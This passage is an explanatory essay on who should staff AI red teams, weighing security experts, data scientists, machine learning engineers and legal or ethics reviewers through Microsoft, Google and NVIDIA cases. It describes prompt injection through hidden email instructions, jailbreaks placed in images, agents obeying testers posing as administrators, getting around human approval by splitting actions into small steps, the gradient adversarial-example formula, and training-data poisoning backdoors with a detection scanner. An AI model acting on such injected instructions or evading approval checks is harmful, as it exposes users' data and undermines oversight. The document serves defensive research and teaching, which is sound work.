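# Who should be on an AI red team: data scientists, machine learning engineers, security experts and legal or ethics reviewers

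## What an AI red team does and who has worked on one

An AI red team deliberately looks for ways in which people could attack or misuse an AI system, or in which the system could harm people who use it in good faith. Its members send the system inputs that an attacker, a prankster or an upset customer might send, record the responses, and report the failures to whoever can fix them. They often do this before the public gets access. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called the practice "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this definition leaves key questions open, including who apart from the developers should take part. Companies and researchers tend to answer that question differently depending on what they expect to go wrong.

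The name comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. Red teaming of computer systems is now an established profession. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) credits it with mature tools and methods and formal procedures for disclosing flaws. AI red teaming is much newer. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in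 November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

Both sides of the argument over staffing can cite this history in support. Security specialists can argue that the working methods, from realistic attack planning to responsible disclosure, come from their field. In the view of Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a designated group challenges the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carries it out, and managers and lawyers can do that as well as engineers can.

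### What the team tests, and what can go wrong

A red team may test a model or the product that a company has built around it. The model is the trained network, such as a large language model (LLM), which has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. The product adds components such as input filters, databases and a user interface, and perhaps permission to read files or send email. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team and argue for testing both. The same LLM could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and a test of the model alone would not reveal that the second use carries far more risk. A team that tests only the model may also report weaknesses that never appear in the finished product, and miss flaws in the ordinary software around it.

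Failures divide roughly into security and safety. In a security failure, an attacker gets something the system should protect, such as private data, a password, or control over what an assistant does on its user's behalf. In a safety failure, the system produces harmful or biased output, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, with or without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters harmful content by accident than when someone extracts the same content on purpose, and they note that most safety research assumes that someone is extracting it on purpose.

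The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a tester can tell whether one has occurred. A tester can usually reproduce a traditional security flaw, and its severity is fairly clear. A model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and not on the next, nobody may know why, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Much of the argument for including people other than security experts is based on this difference.

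Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up constantly in AI red teaming. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Microsoft's team found that a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers laid the same words over an image. A prompt injection puts instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job. For example, a scammer could send a user an email containing a hidden instruction. An assistant summarising the email might then treat the instruction as if it came from the user and include a malicious link in the summary. The user is the victim of this kind of injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak, so a tester who only plays a hostile user will not find it.

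Testers also differ in what they can see. A tester with white-box access can see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the activity inside the network as it runs, and the training data and methods. The weights let the tester calculate how small changes to an input shift the output, and use that to search for an input that breaks the model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as in a chat window. Most commercial systems give outsiders only black-box access. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple hand-made attacks often work as well as calculated ones, and sometimes better. If that holds generally, it weakens one argument for putting machine learning engineers on the team, though engineers also do other work.

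### How Microsoft staffed its team

Google and NVIDIA also run AI red teams, but Microsoft's is fairly well documented, almost entirely by the company itself. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, as Microsoft had done for red teams on its other products. At first they looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for ways to trick older machine learning models into misjudging an input. According to *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024), a separate group of researchers under Forough Poursabzi was meanwhile studying whether generative AI could harm people, either because someone intended it to or because training and evaluation had missed problems. The two groups merged because they thought they would be stronger together. The joint team then added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others, and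 its members together spoke 17 languages.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI red team, studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale and later worked in national security. In Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff describes neuroscience as a personal way into AI hacking, because so much of what works against a chat system resembles manipulating people. El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026) lists military veterans and one person who had served time in prison among the team's members. Microsoft would not tell the newspaper how many people work on the team.

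By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. In 2021 it worked mostly on application security. As Microsoft then added language models to its products, the team increasingly looked for safety failures while continuing its security work, and its staffing changed as a result. The published accounts give the team leaders' reasons for wanting a wider range of people, but they don't include a count of the failures that the original security experts would have missed. They are therefore better evidence of what experienced practitioners believe than of what the extra members contributed.

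Microsoft's red team works separately from the people who build a product. When it finds a failure, it reports it to a measurement team, which assesses how serious the threat is, and the product team then develops a fix. Siva Kumar told El País that Microsoft does not release products with grave unresolved risks, but the company would not say whether the red team had ever stopped a release.

This arrangement complicates any comparison of teams by job title. A data scientist who estimates how often a failure occurs might be on the red team at one company and in a separate measurement group at another. Even at Microsoft the boundary is loose, since the red team's own software, PyRIT, runs large numbers of attacks partly to estimate how likely a given failure is. An organisation with no measurement group would need someone on the red team who can make such estimates, or would have to go without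 them.

Microsoft no longer thinks its staff can cover everything. In July 2026, Siva Kumar announced an alliance with outside specialists in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The alliance began with gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The stated reason was that no single internal team can fully reproduce the expertise in a field, language or region needed to find many of the most serious failures.

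### Experts, crowds and language models

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-team exercises with enough public documentation to study and found three kinds of team. The teams for Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 consisted of experts from inside and outside the companies, in fields such as national security, healthcare, law and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Two other exercises used crowds. Anthropic paid workers from online platforms to attack an early Claude model, and the organisers of the DEF CON conference let attendees attack models from several companies. In the sixth, DeepMind used language models to attack its own language model, Gopher.

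Different kinds of red team had different resources. Crowd members worked under time limits and could only send the models inputs and read their outputs. Experts had more time and computing power, and occasionally a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Attacks by language models usually required full access to the target's weights. Crowds tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested, while experts chose other risks and examined them in more depth. Language models could miss some offensive replies, because the software that judged the replies was trained on existing collections of examples that cover only some kinds of offence.

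The six cases are not enough to show that experts find more than a crowd does. The experts had more time and sometimes better access, and a crowd with the same advantages might have probed more thoroughly too. The sample is also small and leans towards companies that chose to publish, and only half of the cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour found. Anthropic's crowd exercise was the most open, with a released set of 38,961 attacks.

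The three kinds also overlap in practice. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened a red-teaming event to every adult resident of the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the organisers specifically invited security professionals, data scientists, software engineers, ethicists and lawyers. Microsoft's experts trained an AI model to attack GPT-5 and ran more than two million automated conversations, according to El País, but they judged for themselves whether an answer was biased or disturbing.

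Published research has moved heavily towards automation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. The human testers ranged from volunteers who faced no stated requirements to licensed professionals. These counts reflect what researchers publish, and companies may divide the work differently.

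### Six roles

Job titles vary so much that it helps to compare people by the questions they ask about a system. Majumdar and colleagues assign model weaknesses to technical staff, regulatory conflicts to policy experts, conflicts of values to ethicists and real-world effects to specialists in the relevant field. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) makes a simpler distinction between security testing, which needs people with a traditional security background, and tests of a model's content, which need help from ethics, legal or other experts to judge how much a finding matters. The table divides the work a little further, using the assistant that summarises patient records as an example.

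| Role | Question it asks of a system | The same question about a patient-record assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security expert | How could an attacker steal data from this system or take control of it? | Could a hidden instruction in a referral letter make the assistant send records to a stranger? |
| Data scientist | How often does this failure occur, and for whom? | What share of summaries omit an allergy, and is the share higher for some groups of patients? |
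| Machine learning engineer | What in the model or its training produces this failure? | Did further training on hospital notes leave the model able to repeat them word for word? |
| Subject expert | Would this output hurt someone in practice? | Would a doctor who relied on this summary prescribe the wrong dose? |
| Legal reviewer | Is this test lawful, and what legal consequences does a finding have? | May the team use real records, and must the hospital report a leak that the test exposes? |
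| Ethics reviewer | Does the test treat participants, testers and third parties acceptably? | Would patients have reason to object, and who looks after testers who read distressing material? |

One person can hold two of these roles, and on a small team someone often has to. Unlike the other members, the legal and ethics reviewers must answer some questions about the test itself before it starts.

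Few people in the field would drop any of the six questions, but they disagree about who should be at the centre of the team. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, asks for elite teams with expertise in both conventional security and AI systems. It leaves open whether one person must have both, and which is easier to teach to someone who has the other. Meanwhile, people without either kind of expertise are joining the work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes industry teams that now include policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, some of whom may be unfamiliar with the vocabulary of attack. It is hard to test whether such people find harms that specialists overlook or find the same ones more slowly, because time, access and instructions also affect what a team finds. In simulations, Feffer and colleagues changed only the attacking model's instructions, and the share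 of successful attacks changed.

AI models may also take over so much of the attacking that a team mostly needs people who can direct them and check their verdicts. An older dispute concerns authority. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) treats red teaming as labour done by particular people inside particular institutions, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examines which forms of expertise those institutions accept as legitimate. This dispute affects lawyers and ethicists most directly. Some organisations may want them on the team from the first planning meeting, and others only when a test involves real people's data, risks breaking a law or falls under a legal duty to test. That choice determines whether they can still change the test or only comment on its results.

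## The case for building the team around security experts

The argument for building an AI red team around security experts is that attackers usually try the easiest method first. A criminal who wants a company's customer records may get them through the language model, a badly configured database or an employee's stolen password. The model is only one part of the product, and often not the weakest. Where it is the weakest, a few sentences of ordinary English may be enough to misuse it. On this view, a team can call in a model specialist when a test needs one, but it always needs people who can look at a whole product and see how an outsider would abuse it.

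Google's security staff have held a version of this view for some years. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) wrote that attackers seldom target a model on its own unless they want to steal its weights. They added that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company has built the model into a product that can read sensitive information or take actions. Attacking such a product requires considerable knowledge of software, networks and permissions.

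### An engagement from start to finish

An engagement is one planned exercise against one system. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes its stages, which follow the pattern of conventional security testing. For example, the target might be a hospital's patient-record assistant, as in the table above.

The team first chooses an attacker and a goal. Google's team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Its attackers range from government hackers to a malicious employee. For the hospital, the attacker might be a criminal who wants records to sell and can send in referral letters but has no account on the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards, because a team that starts from an attack technique is less likely to find something that matters in practice. This step requires skill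 in threat modelling, which means judging which attackers are plausible and what they could do.

Next the team maps the system. It lists the model, the store of records, the software that scans incoming letters and the staff accounts, and works out what each can read or change. Security experts call this reconnaissance, and they are used to piecing a system together from public documents and leaked configuration files. This work can be easier with AI products. Microsoft's red team spent a year testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of how the agent worked, which testers could often get just by asking it.

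Then the team looks for a weak point. The letter scanner might accept files that it should reject, the assistant might follow an instruction hidden in a letter, or one clerk's account might open every patient's file. Finding these weaknesses takes familiarity with common software flaws and, for the model, some talent for persuasion. It can also take machine learning skill, because testers who cannot reach the real model may train a substitute that behaves similarly and practise on that. Harguess and Ward think effective testers need expertise in both cybersecurity and machine learning.

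A single weakness may not get an attacker to the goal, so the team tries to combine several. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Planning such a route through a system requires knowing the trust relationships between its parts. Microsoft's agent testers often got around the requirement that a person approve an action, in some cases by breaking the action into steps that each looked too minor to review. The company warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal attacks of this kind.

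Testers record what they do throughout. This takes discipline, but without a record nobody can reliably repeat the attack or clean up after it. Finally, testers report what they reached, which defences failed to detect the attack and what might fix the problem. They have to explain the technical failure to the people who will pay for the repair. A hospital manager may not know what to do when told that an assistant is "vulnerable to prompt injection", but will understand that a stranger's letter caused it to send out patient records.

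### Google's approach and its rules

Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. A traditional exploit works the same way every time, whereas someone attacking a model tries to persuade it to break its own rules or act against its user. Many such attacks, including prompt injection, "don't require a PhD in CS and Math". They consider the most important asset to be an attacker's way of thinking, which most red teams already have.

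NVIDIA's testers had similar experiences. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that they often told an agent they were debugging it or were administrators, and that it regularly complied. This supports the claim that attackers can manage without advanced mathematics, but it is weaker support for hiring security experts in particular, since a psychologist or a fraud investigator might also be good at this kind of persuasion.

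Google's AI red team also includes AI specialists, and it simulates attacks such as corrupting training data and extracting text that a model has memorised. It regularly works with the company's conventional red team, which might break into an internal system to give the AI specialists access to the place where engineers train a model. Some people see such cooperation as a reason to merge the two kinds of team. In 2023, Fabian and Crisp called conventional red teams a good starting point, but warned that attacks on AI quickly become complex enough to benefit from specialist knowledge. Google's example therefore supports building the team around security experts but including AI specialists too.

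Google's team also works under strict rules of engagement. It may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They may not touch real customer data, even when a flaw would let them, so they set up synthetic accounts to attack instead. These limits make the exercise less realistic, because real criminals offer bribes, but they keep a test from harming the people it should protect.

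The rules also require a detailed activity log, which Google uses in three ways:

- It gives auditors a trail to check, which protects live systems and data as well as the testers themselves.
- It helps the company's defenders, known as the blue team, tell the exercise apart from a real attack.
- After the exercise, the two teams compare the log with what the defenders detected and what they missed.

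Security experts are also worth having on the team because they have experience with rules like these. Someone who has only tested a chatbot through its text box may never have had to worry about damaging a live service or reading a stranger's messages. The rules don't settle whether a test is lawful, which is a question for a lawyer.

### Simple attacks and old software

Microsoft's team reached similar conclusions from its own operations, where simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, which are calculated from a model's weights. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computing power and access that outsiders seldom have. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than the computed strings of characters that researchers have studied so much. When the team published its lessons in January 2025, jailbreaking most models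 took few resources, so attackers had little reason to try anything more elaborate.

Some security flaws in AI products lie outside the model. One product Microsoft tested used generative AI to process videos, and it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. That version had a known weakness called server-side request forgery, which lets outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video, used the server to reach the company's internal resources and perhaps gained further privileges. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

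The testers found this flaw by scanning the services that the application used, which is routine work for a security expert. Someone checking only the quality of the product's answers could have missed it for months. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a case in which outsiders could reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces in which it sent them. Retraining the model would not have helped, because the leak came from how the service transmitted its data.

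In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team listed the three most significant findings from its tests of dozens of AI applications. Some applications ran model-written code without isolating it properly. Others let a model search company documents without checking whether the user had permission to see them, or let outsiders add their own documents. A third group displayed links or images from a model's output in a way that could send private data to an attacker. A prompt injection can trigger all three problems, but the serious damage depends on how developers built the software around the model. When the team later tested agents, the most common failure was that NVIDIA employees could give instructions to agents they had no legitimate reason to use.

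These findings are good evidence that old kinds of flaw still occur in new AI products. They are weaker evidence of how common such flaws are compared with other failures, because each team found the sort of thing it was looking for. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on the work of NVIDIA's team, called ethics, fairness and trustworthiness important but left them out of the talk's definition of "security". Microsoft's sample also consisted mostly of finished products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the products in the study were models, and the rest were applications, features, plugins and AI assistants. A company that mainly trains models and sells access to them might see a different mix of problems.

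### What real attackers do

Security teams choose their own methods, so their experience is only indirect evidence about criminals. Microsoft's team also cites a study of criminals' own work. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software used machine learning to detect phishing websites, the fake pages that criminals build to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort.

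Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the software's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the pages more closely for signs of deliberate evasion and found decades-old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. They found no evidence in any of the pages that an attacker had used gradients.

The same study looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing how it worked. Teams ranked higher if they needed fewer queries, or attempts against the detector. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winning team was the last. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that researchers who measure the effort of an attack in queries overlook the attacker's time, which may matter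 more. This fits the case for security experts, since experience saves an attacker time.

The phishing evidence has a gap, though. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), three of whom had worked on the earlier study, explain how one commercial detector sorts websites by comparing their appearance with the sites of well-known brands. It flags obvious imitations as phishing, treats pages that resemble none of the brands as harmless, and sends only the pages in between to human analysts. If the detector in the first study worked the same way, the 9,000 pages would not have included any attack good enough to pass as harmless, and carefully calculated attacks are the most likely to have been missed. Apruzzese and colleagues were cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

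A larger study has since confirmed that simple tricks work and found that sophisticated ones do too. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Attackers had often used basic tricks such as removing a logo or changing its colour. The researchers then altered logos themselves, and found that both visible edits and small calculated changes could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos. The calculated changes also worked across detectors, so an attacker might be able to prepare them without using the target model. Criminals may therefore avoid such methods because easier ones still work, and could adopt them if defences against the easier ones improve.

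The claim that real attackers use simple methods is often repeated, but some of its sources are not independent of each other. Hyrum Anderson gave the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) while at Microsoft, and later co-wrote the phishing study that Microsoft's team cited. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, cites the same study for the lack of evidence that attackers use gradients. Microsoft's operations add separate support, but the company has not published a comparison of success rates for simple and gradient-based methods.

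Fabian and Rosenblatt give another reason for caution. Real attacks on AI systems have so far been rare, so red teams have little history to learn from. Attackers have also begun to use AI, which is making their attacks faster and more sophisticated. If AI makes difficult attacks easier to carry out, it may no longer be safe to assume that criminals will choose simple ones. The argument that attackers prefer the easiest method would still hold, but it would give a team more reason to include people who understand models in depth.

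### Failures without an attacker

The security approach fits less well when nobody is attacking the system. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. The hard part was knowing which replies could leave a vulnerable person worse off, and the team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies.

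Security experts can reply that their method doesn't require an attacker. Microsoft's framework for describing a test includes an "actor", who may be a scammer or an ordinary user, and the testers can work through the remaining steps in much the same way. That is a fair answer about planning, but the method doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge the chatbot's replies, so Microsoft sought it from other professions.

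Failures that happen only some of the time are harder to prove than a data leak, which a single stolen record can establish. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, one picture of a male boss with a female secretary would have proved nothing, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times without specifying anyone's gender. They then labelled the people in the images by hand to see how often the pattern appeared.

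Security teams can run repeated tests like this too, and software such as Microsoft's PyRIT makes it easier. They can also go further and stop depending on the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted material could produce any output, including any private information in its input. NVIDIA's team likewise wants firm limits outside the model on who can use an agent and which network addresses it can contact. If the hospital assistant cannot send records to a stranger, it matters much less whether a hidden instruction works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. This is a strong answer when the danger is theft or an unauthorised action, but it does little for the person in distress, because the chatbot's words could themselves cause the harm and the service cannot work without them.

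People may also disagree about whether a failure has occurred. Even in security testing, Harguess and Ward note, success is often a matter of degree. If an attack lowers a system's accuracy by 10%, the testers have to decide whether that is serious for the system's job. Disputes over offensive or biased output are harder still, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that judging it requires a detailed policy covering many situations. A security-led team can ask for such a policy before it starts and bring in subject experts for the cases it cannot judge, as Microsoft's team has done in several operations. It can also follow Harang and leave these questions to somebody else, which gives the team a clear job but means the organisation still has to find people to do the rest.

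Security experts usually aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and don't promise to remove every flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which they expect developers to make harder but never impossible. This gives a company a practical way to decide how much protection against criminals is enough. It doesn't help the company protect someone who gets a harmful answer to an innocent question, because that person wasn't attacking the system and making attacks more expensive would not have prevented the harm.

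## The case for data scientists and machine learning engineers

People write every instruction in ordinary software, so an expert can in principle find a flaw by reading the code. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit a body of data. A flaw in the data can end up in the weights even when the code that runs the model is faultless. People who build and measure models argue that a red team needs members who know how this happens. Without them, the team may miss such a flaw, or find it but be unable to tell how often it causes trouble or where it came from.

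Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files, and ordinary malware scanners look for that. An attacker can also alter the training so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase. A malware scanner won't catch this, because the files contain no malicious code.

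Machine learning engineers and data scientists have different skills, though people often treat the two jobs as one. An engineer knows how developers train a model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task) and run it for users, while a data scientist knows how to choose a sample, label it consistently and estimate a rate from it. Suppose a tester finds that the hospital's patient-record assistant sometimes leaves out an allergy. The engineer might check whether fine-tuning on short discharge notes caused the omission, or whether the software cuts off long records before they reach the model. The data scientist would pick records that resemble those of the hospital's real patients, have two people label the same summaries to check whether they agree, and work out how often the assistant omits an allergy.

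### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs that look unchanged to a person. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate the alterations using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives how fast the loss would change if that number increased slightly. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, while leaving the weights fixed, whereas developers use gradients during training to change the weights so that the loss falls.

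Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the textbook one-step formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε. For one well-known image classifier, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the answer.

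Such small changes can matter because they add up. In a simple model that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the result by εmn. A photograph has so many pixels that the total shift can be large even when no pixel changes much. Random noise mostly cancels out, so a tester who tried only grainy photographs might wrongly conclude that the model was robust. On handwritten digits altered using the formula, one network had an error rate of 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the rate to 17.9% by retraining the network on adversarial examples.

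They blamed the problem on networks behaving too much like that simple weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The formula works whether or not that explanation is right, but an engineer looking for a lasting fix has no agreed cause to start from. A word can't be changed by 0.007, so attacks on language models use gradients to choose which pieces of text to swap in.

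### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons training data by planting material that teaches the model something its developers don't want. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

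Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Making a model produce gibberish is a fairly mild result, and a language model with 13 billion weights is small today. However, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger.

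Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, because a tester would have to hit on the trigger by chance. A security expert would ask who could get documents into the training data, such as a contractor or anyone who can edit a public web page. Checking a model that someone else has already trained is more of an engineer's job. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this purpose at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the trigger does, and it works in four steps:

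1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to fill the gap with memorised training text, especially the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It scores each string by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to be processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output less random.
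4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on clean models in the fixed-reply test. It may do worse on triggers that are not a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to it. That experiment tested the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, but it did not run the whole scanner.

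Explaining a backdoor is harder than detecting one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who disabled the first feature that responded to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

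### Memorised training data

Models also store some of their training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as what happens when a model's weights encode specific training sequences, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce them. Text that appears many times in the training data is much more likely to be memorised, but text that appears only once can be memorised too. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered names, phone numbers and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, along with some material that occurred in only one training document.

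Outsiders can extract memorised text through an ordinary text interface, but they need the source to recognise it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and kept asking them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. They recovered 4% from GPT-4.1, and 10% or less in most of their attempts on other books. The researchers could recognise matches because they had copies of the books. An outsider who received a paragraph of clinical notes from the hospital's assistant could not tell whether the model had copied or invented it. The hospital's engineers could check by comparing it with the notes they had used for fine-tuning.

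Memorisation is easy to measure badly, even with the original text available. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticised a study that reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The study counted any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require about 50 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), or roughly 37 words. It also generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, so chance matches could occur in about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages, which could have revealed some of the wording.

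Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, were genuine, but objects that the study lacked the control experiments needed to show how many short matches were false. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) included one such check. Before fine-tuning models on email addresses, the researchers made sure the models could not already produce them. These details can have legal consequences. Cooper went public after people considering copyright lawsuits asked about citing the disputed figures as evidence.

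### Measuring how often a model fails

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so whether a tester sees a failure depends partly on luck. Suppose a certain prompt makes the hospital assistant leave out an allergy 2% of the time. A tester who tried the prompt 50 times would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no failures. It would take about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

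If 50 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. A data scientist can find this limit by solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate that would give a clean run of 50 only 5% of the time. The result is about 5.8%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version, which would put the limit at 7.1%. The margin of error taught in introductory courses is useless here because it shrinks to zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such margins are unreliable for small test sets and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval.

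These figures apply to one prompt and assume the attempts are independent. A released product receives far more prompts than any test. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but is almost certain to appear in 100,000 uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten riskiest queries to project how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they projected from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but such a forecast is more informative than a test in which nothing went wrong.

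The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's gender-bias test, which used 50 images for each prompt. One prompt described a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. Bullwinkel and colleagues published sample images but no counts, so the counts here are hypothetical. If the boss were a man in 40 of the 50 images, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 67% to 89%, which is strong evidence of a skew. If the developers then changed the model and the count fell to 35, the drop could easily be chance. A data scientist would point this out before anyone generated the images, and would also ask whether to compare the result with an even split or with the actual share of men among bosses, a choice that can't be made on statistical grounds.

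Labelling thousands of responses by hand is slow, so teams often use an automatic judge, usually another language model, to decide which responses count as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what happens when the judge makes mistakes:

measured rate = (share of real failures flagged × true rate) + (share of acceptable responses flagged × (1 − true rate))

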